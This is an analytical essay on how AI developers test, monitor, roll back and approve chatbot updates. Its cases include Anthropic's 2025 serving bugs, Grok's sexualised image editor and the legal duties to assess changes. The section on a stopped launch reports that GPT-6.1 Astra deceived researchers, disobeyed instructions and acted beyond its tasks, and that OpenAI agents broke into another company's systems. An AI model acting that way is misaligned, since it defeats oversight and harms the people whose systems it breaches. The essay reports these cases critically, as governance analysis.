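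The reply is also weaker when the developer already has evidence of a problem. For example, if OpenAI's simulations had been right about GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on self-harm, the live experiments would have exposed people at risk of suicide to unsafe answers. Instead of a canary or a full release, the developer in such a case could first retrain the model or run more offline tests.

Developers can lower the risk without giving up live evidence. Google describes "traffic teeing", in which the software copies live requests to the candidate and discards its answers, so that users see only the current version's answers. Like a replay, this cannot show how a conversation would have continued after the candidate's answers. A developer can also start with informed volunteers, or send sensitive conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI already does for some of ChatGPT's models. If a developer keeps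 vulnerable people out of the early stages, they need a later stage of their own before the full release, with a small group, people reading the answers, and a low threshold for stopping. Otherwise, they will first use the candidate at full release.

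## Noticing a fault after release and reversing it

A staged release catches only the faults that someone is measuring, so some will still reach every user. The harm they do depends on how soon the developer notices them and how quickly it can undo the change.

### Where the first warning comes from

A developer can run its automatic graders on a random sample of live answers and track the share that break its policies. OpenAI did this during its A/B tests of GPT-5.1, comparing two new models with their predecessors on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It had high statistical confidence in only one of the six results, because bad answers were rare and the tests were small. In that one, the new reasoning model handled emotional reliance better than its predecessor. The same model had scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard offline test of emotional reliance (0.785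 compared with 0.812). Both results may be right, because the offline test consists of near-worst cases and the live sample mostly of ordinary conversations.

OpenAI continues these measurements after launch, when more traffic makes them more precise. It uses them to decide whether to add safeguards, such as sending sensitive conversations to a safer model. Rare harms take longer to detect because enough cases must accumulate first. A grader also finds only the harms it has instructions for, and OpenAI admitted that its A/B tests in April 2025 lacked the right signals for sycophancy.

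Alerts from safety classifiers can be faster, because the classifiers already check messages during use. Software can warn staff as soon as the share of flagged messages rises, which is roughly how OpenAI caught the o4-mini snapshot in June 2025. For GPT-6 Astra's work inside the company, OpenAI uses monitors that page staff who can stop the model, though these look for misaligned actions, not harmful answers in a chat. The developer has to choose how large a rise triggers an alert. A popular new jailbreak or a violent news story will set off a low threshold, while a slow increase can stay below a high one for weeks.

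Users can report faults that nobody predicted, but their reports are mixed in with many other complaints. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The rise did not look alarming, and OpenAI traced it to the training for the "Nerdy" personality only months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious. A gradual increase in a dangerous kind of advice could look just as unremarkable at first.

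Social media and the press quickly pick up conspicuous faults. CTV News reported that ChatGPT users shared some of its bizarre replies online before the GPT-4o rollback, and Altman acknowledged the problem that Sunday. Users also discovered Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Grok posts its replies on X, where strangers can see them. A private conversation becomes public only if the user shares it, and people are more likely to share something funny or shocking than a conversation about their own eating disorder.

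A developer's staff may notice a fault without the developer reversing it. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees kept finding dangerous answers after GPT-5's release. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the users' accounts, but executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The article does not compare GPT-5 with the model before it, so the weakness may be an older one and not a regression.

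Privacy rules slow the investigation that follows a warning. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Automatic graders can still count the bad answers in these conversations, but finding the cause often requires the exact text. The rules protect users, but they also make it harder for engineers to read the conversations of people who don't realise that anything is wrong and so don't report it.

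### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 report is the most detailed public account of a developer being slow to notice a fault, though it concerned quality rather than safety. Three bugs in the serving stack made Claude's answers worse during overlapping periods, and users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August.

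The first bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which were being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers and received worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and this sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

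The routing was also "sticky", meaning a user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got many poor answers in a row, while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models then occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious errors appeared in code. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

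The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. It came to light through a chain of earlier fixes:

1. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes lost the most probable next word, and added a workaround.
2. Engineers later traced this to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits, so different steps could disagree about which word was the most probable.
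3. In late August 2025 they released new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

Whether the fault appeared could also depend on which operations had run just before. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and rolled back that model's code on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3's code on 12 September after noticing matching complaints from users. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reverted that model's code as a precaution. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

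A fault like this could in principle affect safety. If the most probable first word of an answer would begin a refusal, losing that word could lead the model to give a different answer. Anthropic described only a loss of quality.

#### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small canary groups first. It says the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An answer with one wrong word can still reach the right conclusion and pass.

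The misrouting was also hard to see in average scores. In an invented example, Sonnet 4 answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of the questions misrouted, its expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.95 points. With 16% misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which would stand out. But either drop would appear only if the test questions were routed the same way as users' messages. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which it says would catch errors like this one.

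The load-balancing change was hard to suspect because it only exposed more people to an existing bug, without altering the model or the code that picks its words. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with its recent releases. The other two bugs had begun only days earlier, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms.

The software developer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. He objected that Anthropic had responded mainly by relying more on evaluations. His criticism is strongest for the compiler bug, because a unit test could compare the shortcut's list of probable words with an exact list, and the result would not depend on how well Claude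 recovered from mistakes. The test would still need to cover the batch sizes that triggered the fault, and it would not have found the misrouting.

Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind asked in the same article whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth it. Using all three gives Anthropic more capacity, but engineers have to validate each infrastructure change on every platform.

Anthropic's later record suggests a partial improvement. When users complained about Claude Code in March 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its serving layer was working. But its evaluations initially failed to reproduce the faults in the product, and it reversed the first of the three changes about a month after it began investigating. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions. Others said they felt "gaslit" by the company's responses, according to Fortune (2026).

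### How a rollback works and what slows it

To make a rollback possible, the developer keeps a complete copy of the previous version, including its weights, system prompt, settings and serving code. Engineers load that version onto some of the servers, check that it works and move a share of the traffic to it. They repeat these steps until nobody is using the faulty version. Reverting only a system prompt can take minutes, because it is a short text.

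Rolling back a large model takes longer because the servers are already busy. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 900 to meet demand. Engineers can take only 100 out of use at a time, so if loading and checking the old model takes an hour for each batch, the rollback takes ten hours. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. A developer can shorten the wait by keeping the old version running on spare servers for a few days after a release, but it has to pay for hardware that is mostly idle.

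Other changes may depend on the one being reversed. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code's instructions for each new model, starting weeks before the release. If it withdrew the model but kept the new instructions, users would get an older model with instructions written for the newer one. That could worsen performance, since the line limiting the length of answers was meant for Opus 4.7 but also lowered Opus 4.6's score.

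Reversing a change on the developer's own servers may leave it running elsewhere. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. It released a fix for the misrouting on 4 September 2025, and its *Model output quality* (2025), a notice dated 9 September, called the issue resolved. But the fix did not fully reach Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI until 16 September. It was still rolling out on Bedrock when the full report appeared, though the bug had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there. Software on users' computers adds another delay. Anthropic fixed Claude Code's lost reasoning in a new version, so anyone who had not updated could still have had the bug.

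Saved conversations can also preserve a fault. A chatbot reads the earlier messages before it writes the next one, so if a faulty version has agreed with a user's delusion for two weeks, the restored version starts from that record. Stored memories could carry the same material into new conversations. Restarting affected conversations would help, but the developer would have to identify them first, and users would lose their history. A rollback also does not remove what the model has already written. In July 2025 xAI had to remove Grok's antisemitic posts from X separately.

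The old version may have faults too. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic, so OpenAI adjusted that version's system prompt as well. In OpenAI's offline tests, going back from GPT-5.1 Instant to the October 2025 version would have reduced bad answers on emotional reliance from 5.5% to 1.4% but increased successful jailbreaks from 2.4% to 15.0%.

Some users also become attached to a particular version. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. A sudden rollback could affect people in the same way, including those the faulty version had made dependent.

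For these reasons a developer may prefer to "fix forward", which means leaving the current version in place and correcting the fault in the next update. GPT-5.5 Instant launched in May 2026 with significant regressions on gore and sexual content. When OpenAI later retested its models together, the launch version scored 0.604 on gore and 0.836 on sexual content, while the update from later that month scored 0.797 and 0.989. Fixing forward kept the new model's improvements, but users had the weaker version until the update, with an extra filter only for erotic content. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765 on gore and 0.914 on sexual content, both significantly worse than the June update it replaced.

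### Patching the prompt, switching off a feature, or going back

Editing the system prompt is the fastest response. Willison compared leaked copies of GPT-4o's prompt from before and after OpenAI's overnight fix of 27 April 2025. The earlier one told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" as a conversation went on. Removing a harmful instruction can fix a fault it caused, but OpenAI still rolled the model back afterwards.

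A prompt can also suppress behaviour that remains in the weights. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI discovered why its models kept mentioning goblins, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to avoid them. OpenAI then published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins. Removing it is harmless, but a patch that users can remove or argue the model out of following would be a weak safeguard against dangerous behaviour. Developers also have little time to check what else the new wording changes when they write an emergency patch.

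Switching off a feature stops the harm even when nobody knows the cause, but it also takes the feature away from everyone. In July 2025, by its own account in Engadget, xAI investigated for several hours before disabling Grok's replies on X, while its other Grok services continued. With harm this serious, it would have been better to switch the replies off first and then look for the cause.

Switching off only part of a faulty feature can leave users able to cause the same harm another way. After an update to Grok's image feature at the end of December 2025, users made sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found thousands of such images an hour. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. But the separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's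 *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the block was not yet working.

Campaigners and British MPs had repeatedly asked xAI to remove or restrict the feature, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*. A faster decision would therefore have helped more in this case than faster detection.

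A full rollback is the most complete of these remedies when training has caused the fault, but it is also the slowest. While preparing the rollback, a developer can switch off the feature if the harm is severe, or patch the prompt if the feature has to stay on.

### How long detection and repair took

The table covers incidents for which the developer or the press has published at least some dates. "Full fix" means the end of the fault on every platform, as far as is known. Times of day are Pacific time.

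| Incident | Start | First noticed | First mitigation | Full fix | Noticed first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok: protection of Musk and Trump (honesty) | February 2025, day unknown | By 24 February | Unknown; soon after users objected | Unknown | Users |
| ChatGPT: sycophantic GPT-4o (safety) | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April, prompt | 29 April, rollback | Unclear |
| Grok: "white genocide" (false claims) | 14 May 2025, 3:15 a.m. | Unknown | Within hours | Within hours | Users |
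| o4-mini: more content flags (safety) | Less than a week before 6 June 2025 | Unknown | 6 June, rollback | 6 June | Automated monitoring |
| Grok: praise of Hitler (safety) | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July | 8 July, about 3 p.m., switched off | By 11 July | Unclear |
| Claude: misrouting (quality) | 5 August 2025 | Early August | 4 September | 16 September; Bedrock unknown | Users |
| Claude: corrupted text (quality) | 25 August 2025 | Unknown | 2 September, rollback | 2 September | Unknown |
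| Claude: compiler bug (quality) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Unknown | 4 September, rollback | 12 September for Opus 3; Sonnet 4 unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT: goblins (harmless) | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | March 2026, personality retired | Unknown | Users and staff |
| Grok: sexualised images (safety) | Late December 2025 | Unknown | 9 January 2026, partly switched off | Unknown | Unknown |
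| Claude Code: less reasoning (quality) | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Unknown; setting made clearer | 7 April | Users |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning (quality) | 26 March 2026 | Unknown | 10 April | 10 April | Users |
| Claude Code: length limits (quality) | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April, prompt | 20 April | Staff tests |

The two Grok faults of May and July 2025 produced shocking public posts, and xAI stopped both within a day. Anthropic took 30 days to release a fix for the misrouting and 34 days to restore Claude Code's reasoning setting. Anthropic's two faults made answers somewhat worse, but no single answer looked obviously broken. Many content-safety regressions would be just as easy to overlook.

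Users were clearly the first to notice the fault in five of the 13 cases, and developers found it first through their own tests or monitoring in two. In the other six, first notice was shared or its source is uncertain. In the July 2025 case, xAI wrote that it "observed" the bad replies, but Grok's account had said that the company acted after "being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users, according to Bloomberg Government. For GPT-4o, OpenAI did not say whether the first warning came from users or its own monitoring.

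These counts probably understate how often monitoring works. A developer that catches a fault within an hour has little reason to announce it, while one that misses a fault for a month may have to explain it to angry customers. The table also leaves out regressions that neither users nor staff have noticed, so it can't show what share of faults developers find.

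## Who can stop a launch

A warning before a launch helps only if someone with the authority to stop the launch acts on it. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but the people who approved it trusted the A/B test more. A company can leave launch decisions to the team that built the change, or give them to people who have less to gain from releasing it.

### Four ways to arrange the decision

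Suppose a team has made a chatbot warmer. Users in the A/B test like the new version, but it does slightly worse in tests on self-harm, and the difference could be due to chance.

If the product team decides whether to launch, it can release an update the same day. It knows the change better than anyone else and can correct its own mistakes quickly. But its managers probably judge it by usage and deadlines, which gives the team a reason to dismiss a doubtful safety result as noise.

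If a safety team must approve an update, the launch waits until the team is satisfied. The team might ask for another thousand test conversations or a retrained model. Its independence depends on who sets its budget and who can overrule it. A safety lead who reports to the head of product may have a formal veto but rarely dare to use it.

A committee can include product, safety, legal and medical staff, and it either decides whether to launch a model or advises someone who does. OpenAI uses an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of company leaders that recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then advises on whether the model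 is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

That board committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. But a few part-time directors can't examine every change to a chatbot's tone, so their veto matters mainly for major models.

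Internal auditors review a sample of past launches to check whether teams followed the rules and whether the rules worked. They report to the board instead of to managers, and they don't approve launches. With the warmer chatbot, they might find a year later that the product team had dismissed six doubtful results as noise, and that four of them were real regressions. That finding would come too late for the people who used those versions, but nobody reviewing launches one at a time would have seen the pattern.

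Jonas Schuett's *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that auditors would give the board a more accurate view of risk and give whistleblowers someone to talk to. Schuett concedes that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits and that audits slow a company down.

A company can have strict rules for one kind of risk and loose ones for another. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists internal and external oversight and conditions for halting development among the elements that developers' policies share. The halting conditions apply when a model gains a dangerous capability before its developer has safeguards ready, so they don't cover a chatbot that only becomes worse at talking to suicidal users.

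### What independent sign-off gains and costs

A product team benefits from an early launch, while users bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Reviewers outside the team don't share that benefit. They also see many teams' launches, while each team knows only about its own. They may therefore notice that an update that makes a chatbot warmer is the fifth in a year to do slightly worse on self-harm tests.

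Experience in spaceflight offers some support for making the people who can stop a launch independent of those responsible for its schedule. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them, while also having a schedule to keep. They recommended giving both powers to a separate engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

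Surveys of ordinary software teams provide evidence against outside approval. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) found that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, and that their changes failed as often as other teams' did. The correlation is based on teams' own reports, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up approval boards. The failures were also mostly outages and degraded service. An outside manager who reads a description of a code change can add little to an automatic test that runs the code, but a psychiatrist who reads a chatbot's answers to people in crisis knows things the engineers don't. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against general approval boards than against specialist reviewers.

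Reviews also cause delay, and a simple queue shows how much. Suppose reviewers can handle μ changes a week on average, teams submit λ a week at random times, and some reviews take much longer than others. In a standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is:

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

If the reviewers can handle ten changes a week and receive five, a decision takes 1.4 days on average. If they receive nine, it takes seven days, even though they spend the same time on each change. A developer can therefore save more time by hiring another reviewer, or by exempting trivial changes, than by making each review slightly less thorough.

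Starting safety work earlier also helps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, recommends working on risks before the final training run so that less work is left for later. For the warmer chatbot, the safety team could agree on the self-harm tests and the largest acceptable drop in performance on them before anyone trains the candidate. The reviewers would then only have to check the results and look for anything unexpected.

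Delaying an update can harm users when the update fixes a problem. The October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example, greatly improved the model's score on OpenAI's mental-health test. Each extra week of review would have left users with the worse version, so safety fixes need a separate, faster release process.

OpenAI has faced criticism for going too fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a senior safety manager at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation speeds up tests with a known pass mark, but it is less useful for deciding whether to believe an experienced tester who thinks the model seems odd.

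#### A launch that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*).

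OpenAI's cancelled launch is good evidence that a developer can stop a valuable product without an outside veto. But the faults involved an agent exceeding its authority, not harmful content in a chat, and they came to light when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny, after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in August although its own simulations showed worse answers on self-harm, so the cancelled launch is weak evidence of how the company treats doubtful results of that kind.

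Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the company's decision but disagreed about what should follow. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders needed a way to find out how they were made. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

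### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025 X made it easy to have Grok edit photos that other people had posted. The feature was free at first, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg. Users replied to women's photos with requests such as "put her in underwear", and Grok posted the results publicly.

Estimates of the scale differ because researchers counted different things:

- Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, 85% of everything it generated. Five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour, as Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports.
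- AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images made by Grok. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.
- Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated it from a sample, so "about" would be more accurate than "at least".

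Even the lowest reading of these figures describes a very large harm. Oh's rate works out at about 160,000 images a day.

#### Pressure from the top

CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported on 8 January 2026 that Musk had met xAI staff some weeks earlier and been very unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. It also reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently announced they were leaving, though their departures don't show that they had objected to the image editor. If the account of the meeting is accurate, requiring the safety team's sign-off would have done little to stop a launch at xAI, because the person who could overrule the team was asking for fewer restrictions.

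#### One restriction after another

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, whose card details could in theory make offenders easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted by Nolan, objected that people can give false details and that identifying an offender does not prevent the image from being made. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images, said many of the accounts harassing her were already verified.

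On 14 January, X banned editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. It also stopped users from generating new images of this kind, but only in places where they are illegal. A woman's protection from generated images therefore depended on the law where the user was, not on whether she had consented.

The restrictions also worked poorly at first. Later that month, Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second.

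Governments reacted faster than usual. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. In December 2026, Vergnolle still described the Commission's case as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.

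#### Why this was a launch failure

A change in behavior is a regression only if an earlier version behaved better, and it is unclear whether an earlier version of Grok did. Grok already had a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, so xAI had deliberately allowed much of what other developers forbid. Nobody has published a comparison of how often Grok fulfilled requests to undress someone before and after the new feature. Even if that rate stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in requests would have produced a thousand times as many images.

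A regression test could have missed the danger of xAI's photo-editing feature, which came from how easy editing had become and from the audience on X. The test would have sent the same requests to the old and new versions and might have shown no difference. Reviewers could have asked before launch what people would do with a tool that alters a stranger's photo and posts the result beneath the original. xAI needed someone who would ask that question and could hold back the feature until there was a good answer.

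### When the written standard is wrong

Even independent reviewers will approve harmful behaviour if the standard they apply permits it. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could write. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed an answer arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules.

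Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and he acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Several departments had already approved the document, so requiring one more approval would not obviously have helped.

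In January 2026, Reuters reported on a court filing in which New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected safety staff's recommendations on sexual conversations between chatbots and minors. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively and that Zuckerberg had said explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

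#### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August and alleged in an amended complaint that October that the company had twice loosened its written rules on self-harm. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's launch, the new Model Spec required it to keep the conversation open, let the user feel heard and offer crisis resources. In February 2025, the parents say, OpenAI removed suicide from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations.

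According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm content rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing fits the parents' argument but doesn't prove it, because his crisis was getting worse over the same months. A revised rule also has no effect on a model until OpenAI trains or instructs the model to follow it.

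The May 2024 change can reasonably be defended, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person more isolated, and the new text still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. But the change made the model's behaviour much harder to test. Software can easily check for a refusal, whereas judging whether a chatbot has supported someone well over hundreds of messages takes clinical skill.

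In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken OpenAI's terms by bypassing the safeguards, and that GPT-4o had undergone mental-health testing before release. His parents' complaint is that the new testing rules were too weak, so the testing doesn't rebut it if the tests followed those rules.

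#### How a looser standard hides a regression

A developer that changes a rule usually changes the grader's instructions and expected answers too. In this invented example, two versions of a model respond to the same 1,000 conversations about self-harm, and the developer grades every response by both the old and new rules.

| Acceptable answers | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 98% |
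| New version | 88% | 97% |

The new version scores worse under either grading rule, but a developer that compares last year's published score with this year's will see a rise from 92% to 97% and report an improvement. Grading both versions by both rules prevents this mistake and takes little extra work, because the answers already exist.

Treating the standard for what is acceptable as part of the product also helps, because a change to it would then need a named author, a stated reason and a reviewer who knows the subject, as a change to the system prompt does. For rules about children or suicide, some of those reviewers should come from outside the company. Publishing the rules makes errors easier to find. The Raine family's lawyers could compare successive versions of the Model Spec because OpenAI had published them, while the public learned of Meta's rules only from a leak.

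### Which changes the law makes companies assess

Company rules are voluntary, but some laws require a company to assess certain changes. These laws differ in what triggers an assessment and which harms they cover.

| Rule | What triggers an assessment | Everyday content harms? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Any significant change to a service's design or operation | Yes: illegal content and content harmful to children |
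| EU Digital Services Act | A new function likely to have a critical impact on the service's risks; also once a year | Yes, on very large platforms and search engines |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting a severe risk | Mostly not |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a substantially modified one | No, only catastrophic risk |

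The British rule comes closest to a general duty to test updates. A company must complete the new assessment before it makes a significant change. Under Ofcom's guidance, a change is significant if, for example, it affects a vulnerable group such as children or makes existing safety measures less effective. Making the chatbot warmer could qualify on both grounds, because assisting suicide is a crime in Britain and the law requires services to protect children from content that encourages it. But the Act was written for services that let users share content or search the web, so a chatbot that offers neither may fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

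The Digital Services Act covers a wider range of harms, including serious damage to people's mental well-being, but it applies in full only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Fewer kinds of change also trigger its requirements. A company could argue that a warmer tone, unlike a new image editor, is not a new function.

Grok's image editor tests both laws. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change, and the Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's functions before deploying them. In a forthcoming study, Vergnolle examines how the EU's risk rules should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. She warns that if regulators can't enforce those rules against images of child abuse, they will have little hope of enforcing them against content whose harm is more disputed. The EU duty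 applies to X as a platform, so it does not clearly cover the same tool in the separate Grok app.

The other two rules are mainly about disasters. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that gives bad advice to thousands of people in separate conversations might never meet that definition, even if more than 50 of them died.

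Under the EU code, OpenAI says it will update its risk report on a model if, for example, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it is about to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. An update can make a model refuse less often without making it more capable, so the first exemption could apply to an update that causes a content-safety regression.

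OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, which leaves it free not to run them. These tests would look for the same severe risks. The framework's category of harmful manipulation concerns influence operations and election interference rather than flattery. OpenAI says it is still at an early stage in assessing this category, and that monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing before release.

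California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but it does not define "substantially modified". Another California law, SB 243, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. That law covers an everyday harm, but it doesn't require a new assessment when the underlying model changes.

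#### A possible model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for regulating medical devices that change often. Since the end of 2022, the law has let it approve a device together with a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. In its 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

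A company that sells software for spotting lung disease in X-rays might plan to retrain it every few months on images from more hospitals. The plan would name the test images and the accuracy each new version must reach. The company could then release any version that passed without applying again. It would need a new application if it wanted the software to detect a different disease that the plan did not mention.

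For the warmer chatbot, a plan might allow monthly changes of tone as long as the new version's score on each safety test drops by less than an agreed margin, and the version goes first to a small group of users and can be rolled back within a day. Adding an image editor or rewriting the rules on self-harm would fall outside the plan and need a full review. Such a plan would suit products that change often because the outside reviewers would do most of their work once. It would also set the pass marks before anyone knew the results or had a launch date to defend.

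The comparison is imperfect. X-ray software has one purpose, and doctors can establish the right answer for each test image, whereas a chatbot will respond to almost anything. A plan would protect users only from the harms it listed, and would have to be revised whenever a new harm appeared. A competent body would also have to approve it, and such a body already exists for medical devices.

### OpenAI's review stages and outside assessors

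OpenAI tightened its reviews after the July 2026 break-in. A model now needs a safety review before staff can use it and another before the public can. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that each review covers the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release. The most capable models also go to outside testers before launch.

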